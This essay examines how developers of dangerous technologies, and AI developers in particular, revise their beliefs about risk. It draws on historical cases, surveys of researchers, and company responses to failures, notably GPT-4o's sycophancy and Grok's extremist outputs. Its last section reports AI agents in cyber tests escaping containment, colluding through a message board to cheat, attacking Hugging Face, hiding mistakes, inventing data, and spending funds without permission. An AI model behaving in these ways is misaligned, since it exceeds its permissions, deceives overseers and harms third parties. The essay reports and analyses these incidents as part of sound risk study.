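In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat recalled asking colleagues forty years earlier why they were staying. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations were right, and those who gave it thought the debate about using the bomb could come after the test. Others said the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed with Rotblat but worried about their careers. He thought most had no scruples about the matter and were content to let other people decide. This is one man's memory of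 conversations with people he disagreed with, but it suggests that some people working on a mission have other reasons for being there.

Robert Wilson, a senior physicist at Los Alamos, organised a meeting there about what the bomb would do to civilisation. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, argued that the scientists should finish the bomb so that the countries founding the United Nations would know such a weapon existed. Wilson found this persuasive. Much later he said that it had not occurred to him to stop when Germany surrendered, and that he couldn't understand why.

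The news about Germany removed a benefit of continuing, and so lowered C, what would be lost by stopping. It was not evidence that the bomb was more dangerous than people had thought. C fell far enough for Rotblat to stop. For many others, a new benefit replaced the old one before they had to decide whether to stop. Their new reasons weren't necessarily bad. Someone who believed that an invasion of Japan would kill hundreds of thousands had a serious reason to continue. But it is suspicious that these scientists kept the same conclusion when their reasons for it changed.

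AI companies may show the same pattern. Altman's stated reason for starting an AI laboratory in 2015 was that someone other than Google should develop advanced AI first. OpenAI had less reason to hurry on that account after it took the lead with ChatGPT in late 2022, but it didn't slow down. It could answer that Google was close behind and that other rivals had appeared by then. Los Alamos was racing one enemy, Germany, whose laboratories investigators could enter and inspect. An AI company can always point to another competitor, at home or in China, whose progress nobody outside can fully check. A developer may therefore never receive the kind of evidence Rotblat did, even if it would sincerely act on it.

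Szilard did respond, though he stayed on the project. In July 1945 he circulated a petition against using the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first been offered surrender terms and refused them, and about 70 colleagues signed. Most of them worked in Chicago, where scientists had also written a report in June urging a demonstration on uninhabited land. Chicago had finished its main part of the project by then, while the physicists in Los Alamos were working day and night to prepare a device for its test, which may explain why they argued less about using the bomb. Scientists in both places clearly saw the danger, and the decision to use the bomb belonged to the government.

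The Manhattan Project's record on physical risk is mixed. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. His colleagues took this seriously. Hans Bethe soon found that it was extremely unlikely, and Teller and two others later analyzed the physics in detail and concluded that a burning atmosphere would lose energy faster than it produced it. Fallout got less attention. The physicists Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee warned in the spring of 1945 that the first test would spread radioactive dust, but Hirschfelder recalled that very few people believed them. The army prepared to evacuate people living nearby if necessary, but it told them nothing beforehand and moved nobody, although some ranches received a good deal of fallout.

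The Manhattan Project scientists were equally committed to their work when they considered atmospheric ignition and when they considered fallout. But ignition would have destroyed everything the project was for, while fallout threatened some ranchers in New Mexico and the project's schedule. Believers in AGI have similar reasons to take extinction more seriously than lesser harms. The comparison is too favorable to AI companies on the larger risk, though, because Bethe could calculate an answer from well-understood physics, and nobody has equations that would show whether an AI more capable than its makers will stay under control.

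### How a weapons laboratory settled doubts

Scientists at Los Alamos worked under the pressure of a war that lasted a few years. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who had earlier campaigned against nuclear weapons, wanted to see how people keep doing dangerous work for a whole career. In the late 1980s he went to live among the staff of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which designed nuclear warheads. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996) he describes how the laboratory's scientists came to feel comfortable with this work.

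The scientists Gusterson met at Livermore included liberals as well as conservatives, some people who had opposed the Vietnam War, and many regular churchgoers. They had not arrived as zealots, and had often chosen the laboratory for its equipment and interesting physics, or because they disliked competing for grants at universities. Once there, they learned what Gusterson calls the laboratory's central axiom, that it builds nuclear weapons so that nobody will ever use them. This gave newcomers with doubts an answer that friendly and intelligent colleagues had already accepted. Secrecy also helped persuade them, because it kept them from discussing their work with their families and drew them closer to colleagues.

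Gusterson argues that successful nuclear tests made weapons scientists more confident that humans could control nuclear weapons and that deterrence was reliable. A designer might spend years preparing a test in Nevada, under great strain, and a success brought status and a feeling of mastery over something terrifying. But a successful test showed only that the device worked, so it could not establish either belief.

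An AI company could easily make that mistake. Each time it releases a model and nothing terrible happens, its staff learn something about that model and their own safeguards. They learn much less about whether they could control an AI far more capable than they are. But after being frightened, working carefully and coming through safely several times, they may feel they have answered that harder question too.

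Gusterson applied the same analysis to the laboratory's opponents. Anti-nuclear activists learned to fear nuclear war through films, workshops and imagining its aftermath, just as the scientists learned not to fear it. Neither group's feelings measured the risk of war. One could say the same about the feelings of people in offices or online forums where everyone expects AI to bring utopia, in the first case, or extinction, in the second.

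The selection effect that Leahy describes at AI companies also limits Gusterson's account, because an observer at Livermore meets scientists whose doubts the laboratory settled but few people whose doubts kept them away. Livermore's scientists earned salaries from a public institution and held no shares in its work, so an institution can evidently settle doubts about dangerous work without making anyone rich. AI companies add a financial motive, but their staff are freer to argue about the dangers in public than anyone with a security clearance was.

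The government set up Livermore in 1952 partly to compete with Los Alamos, and scientists at each laboratory reviewed the other's designs. They had the clearances and knowledge to find mistakes, so secrecy alone doesn't rule out expert criticism. AI companies could in principle let a competitor's engineers, or an equally skilled public body, examine a model before release. Both laboratories agreed, however, that the weapons should exist. A reviewer from Los Alamos might say that a warhead would fail, but was very unlikely to say that the country was better off without it. Competing AI companies may check each other just as selectively, because most of them believe that someone must build AGI.

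### Political conviction and environmental risk

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how a few eminent American physicists, including Frederick Seitz, Fred Singer and William Nierenberg, spent years disputing the evidence of harm from, between them, second-hand smoke, acid rain, ozone depletion and global warming. They were not specialists in most of these subjects, but they were famous and had connections in Washington, and newspapers often presented them as one side of a scientific debate.

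Some money was involved, as Seitz had run a research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, but Oreskes and Conway think that conviction was more important. These men had made their careers in Cold War science and were fierce anti-communists. They saw environmental regulation as a step towards government control of the economy, so they came to treat evidence that supported regulation as an attack on freedom. On this account, they denied environmental problems because they opposed regulation.

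The astronomer Robert Jastrow belonged to the same circle. In 1984 he, Seitz and Nierenberg founded the George C. Marshall Institute, which first defended President Reagan's missile shield and later disputed climate science. Yet in 1974 Jastrow had written soberly about what Apollo had failed to settle. He could evidently accept an awkward result about the Moon, where no policy depended on the answer. If Oreskes and Conway are right about him, a scientist's general open-mindedness does not reliably predict how they will treat evidence that touches their politics, and the same would apply to AI researchers with excellent records in other fields.

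Oreskes and Conway infer motives from what people wrote and whom they worked with, and some dispute their conclusions. Nicolas Nierenberg and two co-authors published a detailed defence of the 1983 climate report whose committee his father, William, had chaired. They argued that the report reflected what most of its expert authors thought at the time and was not an attempt to play down the danger. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to honest doubt about each separate study, because the same few people rejected the evidence on smoke, acid rain, ozone and climate, and the main thing those subjects have in common is regulation. A single company's response to a single test could not show such a pattern.

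Something similar could happen with AI in either direction. An investor who thinks regulation would let China dominate the future has a motive to find the evidence of danger weak, while a campaigner who already wanted to break up the large technology companies has a motive to find it strong. In both cases it would help to ask how the person treats evidence of a danger whose remedy suits them.

The physicists in *Merchants of Doubt* attacked other people's research, however, while AI developers often judge their own, and that difference counts against the AI companies. In 1985 scientists of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone layer over their station was thinning drastically each spring. They had measured it from the ground for decades, and they didn't make or sell the chemicals responsible. Singer and others could cast doubt on the findings but couldn't stop anyone from making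 more measurements, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals. The independent evidence for climate change was just as public, but political action took far longer. Outsiders can't make comparable measurements of an unreleased AI model unless the company gives them access.

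## What surveys and forecasting studies show about developers' beliefs

In August 2026 Anthropic surveyed its own staff and had a polling firm ask US adults most of the same questions. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues report in *The AI expectations gap* (2026) that 91% of the staff who answered expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then.

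Anthropic's staff and the US public largely agreed about what AI could already do, so their disagreement is mostly about the future. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. If faith in AI blinded staff to its unwelcome effects, we might expect the link to be weaker among them, for instance because they assumed that new jobs would appear for everyone. Sacher and colleagues think the staff differ from the public mainly in their experience of AI. Among staff, 59% said a task takes them a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. But people who already expected rapid progress are more likely to apply to Anthropic, and a single poll can't separate the two explanations.

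A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes the samples. The staff figures come from 1,334 people across all departments, and Anthropic did not weight their answers to match its workforce. The 10,980 US adults came from an opt-in online panel. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of them answered "don't know", and the analysis excluded those answers. Including them would lower the 39% to somewhere between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. They were also answering their employer, which may have discouraged some doubters.

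These questions covered AI's future capabilities and their effects on work. Someone who expects a Nobel-level AI by 2030 may think it will cure cancer or kill everyone, so the 91% measures how capable Anthropic's staff expect AI to become, not how safe they think it is.

### How worried AI researchers are

The best-known source on beliefs about danger is a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts, conducted in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 according to its *FAQ*. In the 2023 survey, half of the respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that about 20,000 researchers were invited. Vijai Robotics Tech Pulse (2025) reports that 2,778 took part, so the response rate was about 14%.

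So many people didn't respond that we can't infer much about the whole field from the survey. In principle, the share of all 20,000 who would have said 5% or more could be anywhere from 7% to 93%, though the true share is unlikely to be at either end. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to answer because he thought many of the questions took an extinction-minded view for granted. If other sceptics declined for the same reason, the published figures overstate how worried researchers are.

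The same survey offers some evidence that researchers' beliefs do change. Respondents in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years sooner than respondents had said in 2022. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds. Different people answered each time, which may explain some of the shift but seems unlikely to explain all of it.

The wording of a question also strongly affects the answers. Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked researchers to describe their worries in their own words, and only about 3% mentioned existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). Researchers instead mentioned misinformation, job losses and surveillance. This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at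 5% when asked for a number and still name surveillance when asked what worries her, since it is already happening. Open questions show which dangers researchers have in mind, and so which ones they are likely to look for.

Surveys and forecasting studies include few staff of frontier AI companies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts, nearly all of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Nine of them worked at a frontier AI company.

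### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the reasons behind experts' risk estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. Of the 111 in the sample, two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% on AI safety.

Of these experts, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. They may think the danger is real but exaggerated, so the 77% can't be read as a count of people who are alarmed.

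The answers fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that AGI should come soon. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that will try to preserve itself and may escape control, and they wanted development to go more slowly.

Safety researchers agreed most strongly that existing methods could produce AGI, averaging 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. In this sample, belief in AGI tended to go with worry about it, and the industry engineers were lowest on both. Critics who say that faith in AGI makes developers complacent would expect the opposite. However, the sample included only about 18 people from industry and 10 safety researchers, and Field did not single out people at frontier companies.

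Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about safety research. Only 21% of the experts surveyed were reasonably familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would have reason to pursue some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suspects that much scepticism comes from not having read the arguments.

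The causation could easily run the other way, since people who are worried have more reason to read about safety. The correlation therefore doesn't show that teaching people safety concepts would make them more worried. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. The link was modest, too. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation.

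Field's own experiment is another reason to doubt that unfamiliarity is the main cause of scepticism. Each expert read one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, the warnings should have reduced scepticism, but opinions barely changed and the changes were not statistically significant. However, only 87 people remained by that stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could not have detected a small effect.

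A Harvard audience changed its views much more readily. After a public talk and discussion on existential risk from AI, the audience's median estimate of the danger if development went ahead unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Under Bayes' rule, that shift corresponds to evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. People who already knew the subject shifted less, but they weren't necessarily being stubborn, since someone who has heard an argument before should already have taken it into account.

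### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, gave 22 people who disagreed about the risks of AI eight weeks to read, debate, hold video calls and possibly change their minds. Most of the 11 sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The 11 worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

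The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* compares the forecasts of sceptics and worried experts before and after a debate. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples humanity by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The worried group's median moved much further in percentage points, but the odds changed by similar factors, rising by a factor of 1.2 for the sceptics and falling by a factor of 1.3 for the worried group. Many participants said the debate wasn't what had changed their forecasts.

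Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the deadlock. They started from different views of history. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts were thinking of the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted long chains of reasoning about the future, much as Amodei does in his dispute with Mowshowitz.

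Both sides said what would change their minds. Sceptics would worry more if independent testers found that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The worried experts would worry somewhat less if no such ability had appeared by 2030. But the answer to even one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

One reader of the results argued on an effective altruism forum that the two sides had unequal reasons for bias. If the worried experts are right, the reader argued, they may be among the most important people in history, and stories of salvation and doom give life a "quasi-religious" meaning. A superforecaster would lose little by going from 0.1% to 2%. This is a fair challenge to safety-minded people, and Hao makes the same charge against the doomers. But the experiment doesn't support it, because the worried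 experts, who would supposedly lose more by changing their minds, moved at least as far as the superforecasters. Superforecasters also have a reputation to protect, which they built by usually predicting slow change.

It is also fairly normal for experts' beliefs to change little when they argue. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that among scholars who had worked with an opponent on a shared study, about 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said there was no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. The AI debaters didn't even have new data. They had mostly the same arguments they had started with, and repeating those for eight weeks shouldn't move a good reasoner very far.

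### Whose forecasts came true

In a larger tournament in 2022, the institute had asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity. Some of their short-term forecasts can now be checked. AI did better than both groups expected, and the superforecasters were further off:

| What AI achieved | Chance given by experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
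| The score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts had given each of these results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. This is decent evidence that the experts understood the pace of AI better, but the four results aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated AI in general would have missed them all.

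The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports, however, that experts were too optimistic about climate technology, and more so than the superforecasters. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect a lot from it, and AI happened to meet those expectations. Across all 38 settled questions, on subjects from AI to bioweapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

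The better forecasters don't agree about extinction, so we can't rely on them for a more trustworthy estimate of that risk. The institute found almost no correlation between a person's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. AI experts deserve some extra trust about how fast models will improve, but their record so far gives us little reason to trust them more than others about whether those models will turn against humans.

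### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the institute has run a regular panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results, in which the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were predicting. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, which is about 6% a year if spread evenly over the years. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of these famous mathematical problems. The experts weren't strictly wrong, but they would probably have been surprised that it happened so soon. On this question the company leaders' expectations look better than the panel's.

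*Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch announcement, also misstated one of the panel's early results. It gave the chance of slow AI progress by 2030 as 28%, but panelists had been asked which of several scenarios would be closest to reality. Readers noticed the error, and the institute agreed to fix the wording.

Because the same people answer repeatedly, the panel can reveal individual changes of mind that one-off surveys miss. In April and May 2026, panelists again rated how much AI will matter by 2040, as they had nine months earlier, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed.

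So the more sceptical group moved about twice as far, in the direction that events had gone, as we would hope of people who respond to evidence. But individual answers did not all follow the averages. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15% went up by more than that, and 11% went down by more. About 30 people therefore expected AI to matter considerably less after nine months of rapid progress than they had before. Some may have had good reasons, and others may have forgotten their first answers.

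The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates seem very late compared with what Anthropic's staff expect, but the panel's definition of AGI is demanding. The system must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could make a Nobel-level discovery years before it met that definition.

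The panel also predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5, when the record was 1.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing group METR reported a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the progress the experts expected by the end of the year had come within a few weeks.

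None of these repeated questions was about danger. People can expect AI to matter more and also think it safer, and in the same survey 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected its effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, against 42% of the public. *When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026) notes a similar gap in a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, in which 1,013 AI experts were more hopeful than the public in nearly every area. We therefore know that informed people have raised their estimates of AI's power, but not whether bad test results or accidents have changed their estimates of its risk.

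### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for research that led to today's AI. After all three saw the same new language models in 2023, Hinton and Bengio became more worried about the risks of AI, but LeCun did not.

Hinton left Google that May to speak freely about the danger. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He had also come to suspect, like the doomers Hao interviewed, that digital systems have an advantage over brains because they can share what they learn. He reached this view late in a career spent trying to make computers learn as brains do. In December 2024 he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within three decades at 10% to 20%. By August 2025 he was a little more hopeful, suggesting that people might survive if AI could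 be made to care for them as a mother cares for her baby.

Bengio had assumed human-level AI was decades, perhaps a century, away. After ChatGPT, he thought it might take 5 to 20 years. He had known the arguments about losing control of AI well before then, and has said that wanting to feel good about his work helped keep him from taking them seriously. This is a rare first-hand report of motivated reasoning by a leading AI researcher, and in his case it made him less concerned about the risk. In 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build AI that has no goals of its own, and in October 2026 he urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies.

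LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was not persuaded. Field cites a 2023 post in which he put the chance of catastrophe below 1%. LeCun argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they don't understand the physical world or plan well, and that a more intelligent machine would have no built-in wish to dominate anyone. He says engineers would make it safe gradually, as they did with jet engines. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to found a company that builds AI on a different design.

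If LeCun is right that language models are a dead end, an impressive one is weak evidence of danger, and he had no reason to react to ChatGPT as Hinton did. The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence against that view, at least for problems that a computer can check, but they don't affect his argument about the wish to dominate. As for motives, LeCun's new company benefits if investors doubt language models, but he doubted them long before he started it. Hinton gave up a job at Google, but he was 75 and could afford to leave.

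These cases are too selective to show that two in three leading researchers respond to evidence. We hear about Hinton and Bengio because they are famous and changed their minds in a dramatic direction, toward greater worry. An engineer who quietly becomes less worried doesn't get an interview. If only 1% of 10,000 AI researchers changed their minds, there would still be 100 converts, enough for a newspaper to suggest that opinion in the field is shifting. Hinton and Bengio are also old friends who reacted to the same models within months of each other, so they count as fewer than two independent cases.

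To measure how often developers change their views in response to evidence of risk, someone would have to survey a large group of staff at the frontier companies about how dangerous they think their models are, then survey the same people again after an incident or a bad test result. Anthropic showed in August that it can get more than a thousand of its staff to answer a questionnaire. It could run the first survey before its next major release and later publish both sets of answers.

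## How companies responded when their own systems caused harm

Without surveys of staff from before and after an accident, the best evidence of how developers respond to risk is what their companies did when something went wrong. OpenAI and xAI have both had public failures, and their leaders have quite different ideas of what makes AI dangerous. We can compare what each company knew, what it stood to lose by acting, what it did and what reasons it gave.

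### The flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, a fault researchers call sycophancy. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave a fuller explanation. Engineers train a model partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers, other systems score them, and the engineers adjust it to produce more answers like those that scored well. For this update, they added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. People often like answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably rewarded flattery. OpenAI thinks this and other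 changes together weakened the part of the score that had limited flattery.

Before OpenAI launched the new version of GPT-4o, the automatic tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the experienced staff who try out each model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI decided to launch because of the users' positive reactions.

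Those reactions were almost useless as evidence about flattery. If a good update and a flattering one would each please users 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1, and users' approval shouldn't change anyone's estimate of which kind it is. The testers' unease was better evidence. Suppose testers feel that something is off with 60% of bad updates and 20% of good ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. A manager who initially saw a 10% chance that the update was bad should then have raised that estimate to 25%. Waiting a week or two to find out what was bothering the testers would have done little harm, since OpenAI considered the update too minor to announce.

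OpenAI withdrew the update quickly. By Sunday 27 April it had enough evidence to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but it had a working replacement and lost very little by using it.

OpenAI was also fairly candid about its mistake. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, called its first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good engineering report on a system failure. In the second explanation, OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over bad behaviour, even if the numbers looked good.

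OpenAI said it launched the update because users liked it. That is a commercial reason, or at least one that any consumer business might give, and it has nothing to do with AGI. The *New York Times* later reported that people who had the flattering version in the trial were more likely to come back the next day.

OpenAI's idea of what was dangerous probably did affect what it looked for. The safety tests that could block a release were mostly about malicious users, and OpenAI also checked whether potentially frontier models could help with cyberattacks and bioweapons. It was working on tests for deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release. A model that told an unstable person what they wanted to hear would have passed every test that could block its release, because no one was trying to misuse it.

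Even so, people who worry about AGI had reason to find the episode alarming. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for the company to have released a model with such different goals from the ones it wanted. OpenAI's published rules for its models include a section against sycophancy. The harm therefore fit the usual worry that AI won't do what its makers intend, but OpenAI handled it in its launch process as a matter of personality and tone.

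### Users in distress

OpenAI had evidence before the update that some people relied heavily on ChatGPT. In March 2025 it published research with the MIT Media Lab that included a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people. Those who used ChatGPT most tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, though lonely people may simply use it more. OpenAI admitted in May that its pre-launch checks did not yet include its research on emotional reliance. The company had also been slow to notice how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

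Restoring the earlier GPT-4o did not solve this problem. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. He died two weeks before the flattering update came out. OpenAI denies responsibility, but on the day the parents sued, it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which a desperate person is likely to have. A month later it introduced parental controls.

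In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. Many of them would have been in distress without ChatGPT, so the estimate is not a count of people it harmed. But a small fault in how the model handles such conversations could affect many vulnerable people. OpenAI published the estimate along with an updated model, after consulting more than 170 clinicians on the update.

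OpenAI had taken four days to begin withdrawing the flattering update and about five months after that to introduce parental controls. Some of the difference is technical, since OpenAI had no earlier version of ChatGPT to restore that handled long conversations well. Commercial interest probably contributed too. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August, many users complained, some because they had lost what felt like a companion. The company soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers and did not retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026. One could defend this on welfare grounds, because losing a companion overnight might also hurt people, but it also suited OpenAI commercially, since customers were paying for access to the old model.

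This history fits the prediction that people preoccupied with AGI will overlook present harms to users. It fits equally well with the simpler explanation that the companies were chasing approval and daily use. Social media companies did the same and learned late what this did to some of their users, though most of them had no beliefs about AGI.

### Grok and the search for truth

xAI says that its purpose is to understand the universe, and Elon Musk, who founded it in 2023, wants its chatbot Grok to be "maximally truth-seeking". He also thinks this will make AI safe. He has argued that training an AI to be politically correct teaches it to lie, which is dangerous, while a curious AI would want to keep humans around because they are interesting. If he is right, a chatbot that offends people is a much smaller worry than one that has learned to avoid giving offence.

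In early July 2025 xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok's account on X, Musk's social network, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". That day xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction and stopped Grok from replying in text. Four days later it apologised and blamed a faulty update, live for 16 hours, that had told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please.

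Both companies blamed a model that agreed too readily with its users. xAI's explanation is plausible, because a chatbot that copies the tone of extremists will sound like an extremist. But it explains only how the instructions reached Grok. Someone at xAI wrote those instructions, and they closely match Musk's views about political correctness. This is the clearest case here of an ideological conviction helping to cause harm.

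xAI's reaction was nonetheless fast, and it came before governments stepped in. A Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's content the next day, and Poland said it would complain to the European Commission. The pressure up to then had come from users, campaigners and the press. As with GPT-4o, the company gave up very little, since it only had to take out a few lines of text. It launched its next model, Grok 4, the following day.

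xAI had also had a warning in May 2025, when Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change and promised to publish Grok's instructions and have staff monitor its answers around the clock. It did publish the instructions, which allowed outsiders to read the line about political incorrectness. The faulty update in July still ran for 16 hours.

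xAI's truth-seeking mission may have helped with a smaller problem. Users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. This was embarrassing for a company that claims to seek the truth, and within a week xAI told Grok to rely on its own analysis. Critics can hold a company to an ideal it has stated, at least when the company loses nothing by meeting it.

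Around the end of 2025, people began using Grok on X to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation in Grok's replies to paying subscribers. Paying users are easier to identify, but the British government said this insulted victims by turning an abusive service into a premium one. On 14 January, X announced that it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok on X to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Reporters later found that Grok still sometimes produced such images.

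By 14 January, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation. California's attorney general announced another that day. Musk had put the responsibility on users early in the month, saying that people who made illegal images with Grok would face the consequences. He also accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship.

xAI can't easily plead technical difficulty for the two weeks it took. Competitors had filters against such requests, if imperfect ones, and X showed that it could restrict the feature once it decided to. Truth-seeking doesn't explain the delay either. A fabricated picture of an undressed woman is false, so the company's stated mission gave it a reason to act sooner. Musk's dislike of restrictions on speech is a better candidate, and so is the wish to keep a popular feature. We can't separate the two,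 because they recommended the same thing. In July 2025 there had been no commercial reason to keep a chatbot that praised Hitler, and xAI acted within a day.

### Agents that went further than anyone had asked

OpenAI's worst incident so far came to light in July 2026. Its staff were testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced the usual safeguards to see the agents' full abilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the agents escaped the test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to target it. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) says that about 1,200 agents had used a message board to cheat on their test together, and about 700 joined the attack to get the answers.

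OpenAI's concern about hacking led it to test for that danger, but did not make the testing safe. The accident happened during the testing, and the company missed several chances to notice what the agents were doing. Jackson and Ford report, for example, that an internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in the day after, then reviewed billions of past training and test runs. It published six more cases on 16 September, and by mid-October there were 19. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that hid their mistakes, invented missing data and uploaded files to public websites without permission. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent that took 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website and another that spent cryptocurrency from a wallet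 its testers had not given it. Both agents went ahead despite doubts in their written reasoning about whether they were allowed to.

Most of the 19 cases date from May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. Forlini reports that the earliest was in January, but Fried and Sabin place it in the previous October. Because OpenAI searched so hard, we can't use the total to compare it with companies that may not have looked.

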